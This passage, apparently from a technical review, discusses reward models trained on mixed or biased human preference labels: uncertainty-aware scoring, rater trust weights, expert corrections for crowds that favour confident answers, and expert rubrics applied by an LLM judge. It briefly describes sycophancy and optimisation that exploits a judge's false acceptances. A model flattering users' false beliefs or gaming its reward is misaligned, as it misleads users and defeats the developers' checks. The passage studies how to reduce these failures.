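Researchers tested reward models on Anthropic's early preference data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They removed the record of which criterion each rater had used. A standard reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful reply on 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A model that learned a range of scores for each answer, and judged the answer by the bottom end of that range, preferred the harmful reply on 13.4%. It was slightly less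 accurate at predicting which answer raters found more helpful (66.2% against 68.2%).

The low end of the range was informative because about half the labels came from people who had been looking for harm. If no rater notices a dangerous dosage, the answer containing it will have a narrow range of high scores. Judging answers by the low end would also penalize those that raters disagree about only because of style.

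Zhang and colleagues retested one version of the method on MultiPref, where it correctly predicted raters' choices only 53.3% of the time. Their own version, which also uses ties and the strength of each preference, reached 66.4%, about the same as a standard reward model. But given one pair that strongly divided raters and one that didn't, their version would identify the divided one 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the standard model. This version could help a developer choose pairs for experts to review, although it would miss pairs on which the crowd is unanimously wrong.

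A third approach keeps track of who gave each label. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater *k* a trust value α<sub>*k*</sub>, which the model learns along with the scores:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\alpha_k (r_A - r_B)\right)$$

If A scores one point higher than B, a rater with a trust value of 1 prefers A 73% of the time, a rater with a value of 0 prefers A 50% of the time, and a rater with a value of −1 prefers A 27% of the time. The model learns from the rater with a value of −1 by reversing the labels. Hosseini and colleagues call every source of labels an "expert", regardless of its expertise.

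The method needs most raters to be reliable. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged, so it's impossible to tell from the labels alone which version is right. In simulations where most raters were reliable, the method recovered the right version about 99% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues also tested it on four simulated control tasks, where it did better than treating all raters equally, but they did not test it on language.

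This method would probably fail, as the Dawid–Skene algorithm does, when the crowd follows a surface cue, because the experts would then look less trustworthy. A single trust value can't describe raters who are right on ordinary pairs and wrong on misleading ones. A developer could fix the trust values of known experts in advance, but the method would then depend on expert labels.

### Remedies that need expert labels

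Votes alone can't separate quality from a cue that every rater follows. If all raters add 1.5 points for a confident tone, their labels look exactly like those of people who think confidence really is worth 1.5 points. Labels from experts who ignore tone can separate the two. In the example with the hedged and confident answers, the wrong answer leads by 0.5 points in the crowd's votes and trails by 1 point in the experts' votes. The 1.5-point difference is the weight that the crowd gives to confidence.

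A developer could then subtract 1.5 from the score of every equally confident answer. Unlike a correction to the crowd's average, this changes individual scores. If the crowd's preference were already well measured, an estimate of the weight from 200 expert labels on pairs like this one would usually fall between 1.2 and 1.8. The correction works only if the developer can measure the cue, the crowd gives it a similar weight across topics, and it doesn't influence the experts' ratings.

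Shapira and colleagues propose a smaller penalty on agreement with a user's false belief, just large enough to stop optimisation from making such agreement more common. Their formula gives the confident answer a penalty of 0.5, so both answers score 1. Wrong answers would then stay at 10% however hard the developer optimised. Subtracting the full 1.5 would make them rarer. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their formula in training, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which a penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy. A developer using the formula has to know which prompts contain a false belief, and on specialist subjects that takes an expert or a reliable source.

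An expert can also set the standard before anyone compares answers by writing a rubric, or list of scoring criteria. For a question about a painkiller, a pharmacist might give five points for the correct maximum dose, subtract five for recommending a dangerous combination, and add one for saying when to see a doctor. An LLM judge checks an answer against each criterion, and the total becomes the reward. A confident tone doesn't raise the score because it isn't among the criteria. Once the pharmacist has written the rubric, the judge can apply it to any number of answers.

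Current evidence on rubrics is mostly indirect, and neither of the two results here tests rubrics written by experts. In the labelling experiment by Liu and colleagues, model-written criteria helped much less than tools and strict rules for checking. Their 2025 benchmark results include LMUnit, a model that scores answers against written criteria. LMUnit was right on 87.2% of factual comparisons, compared with 84.6% for the team's own 8-billion-parameter reward model, but it did worse on average across all categories (82.1% against 84.1%). LMUnit is nine times larger, so the criteria may not explain its advantage on facts.

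Expert rubrics have weaknesses that such a test would need to cover. The judge may accept a confident false statement as meeting a criterion, and optimisation will favour answers that it wrongly accepts. If the judge passes 5% of a model's wrong answers, a batch of 16 wrong answers has a 56% chance of containing at least one that passes. An expert may also leave out something important, since the criteria that experts stated in Lin and colleagues' study seldom helped a model reproduce their scores. On questions like those that the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed about, each expert would write a different rubric, so the developer would still have to choose between them.
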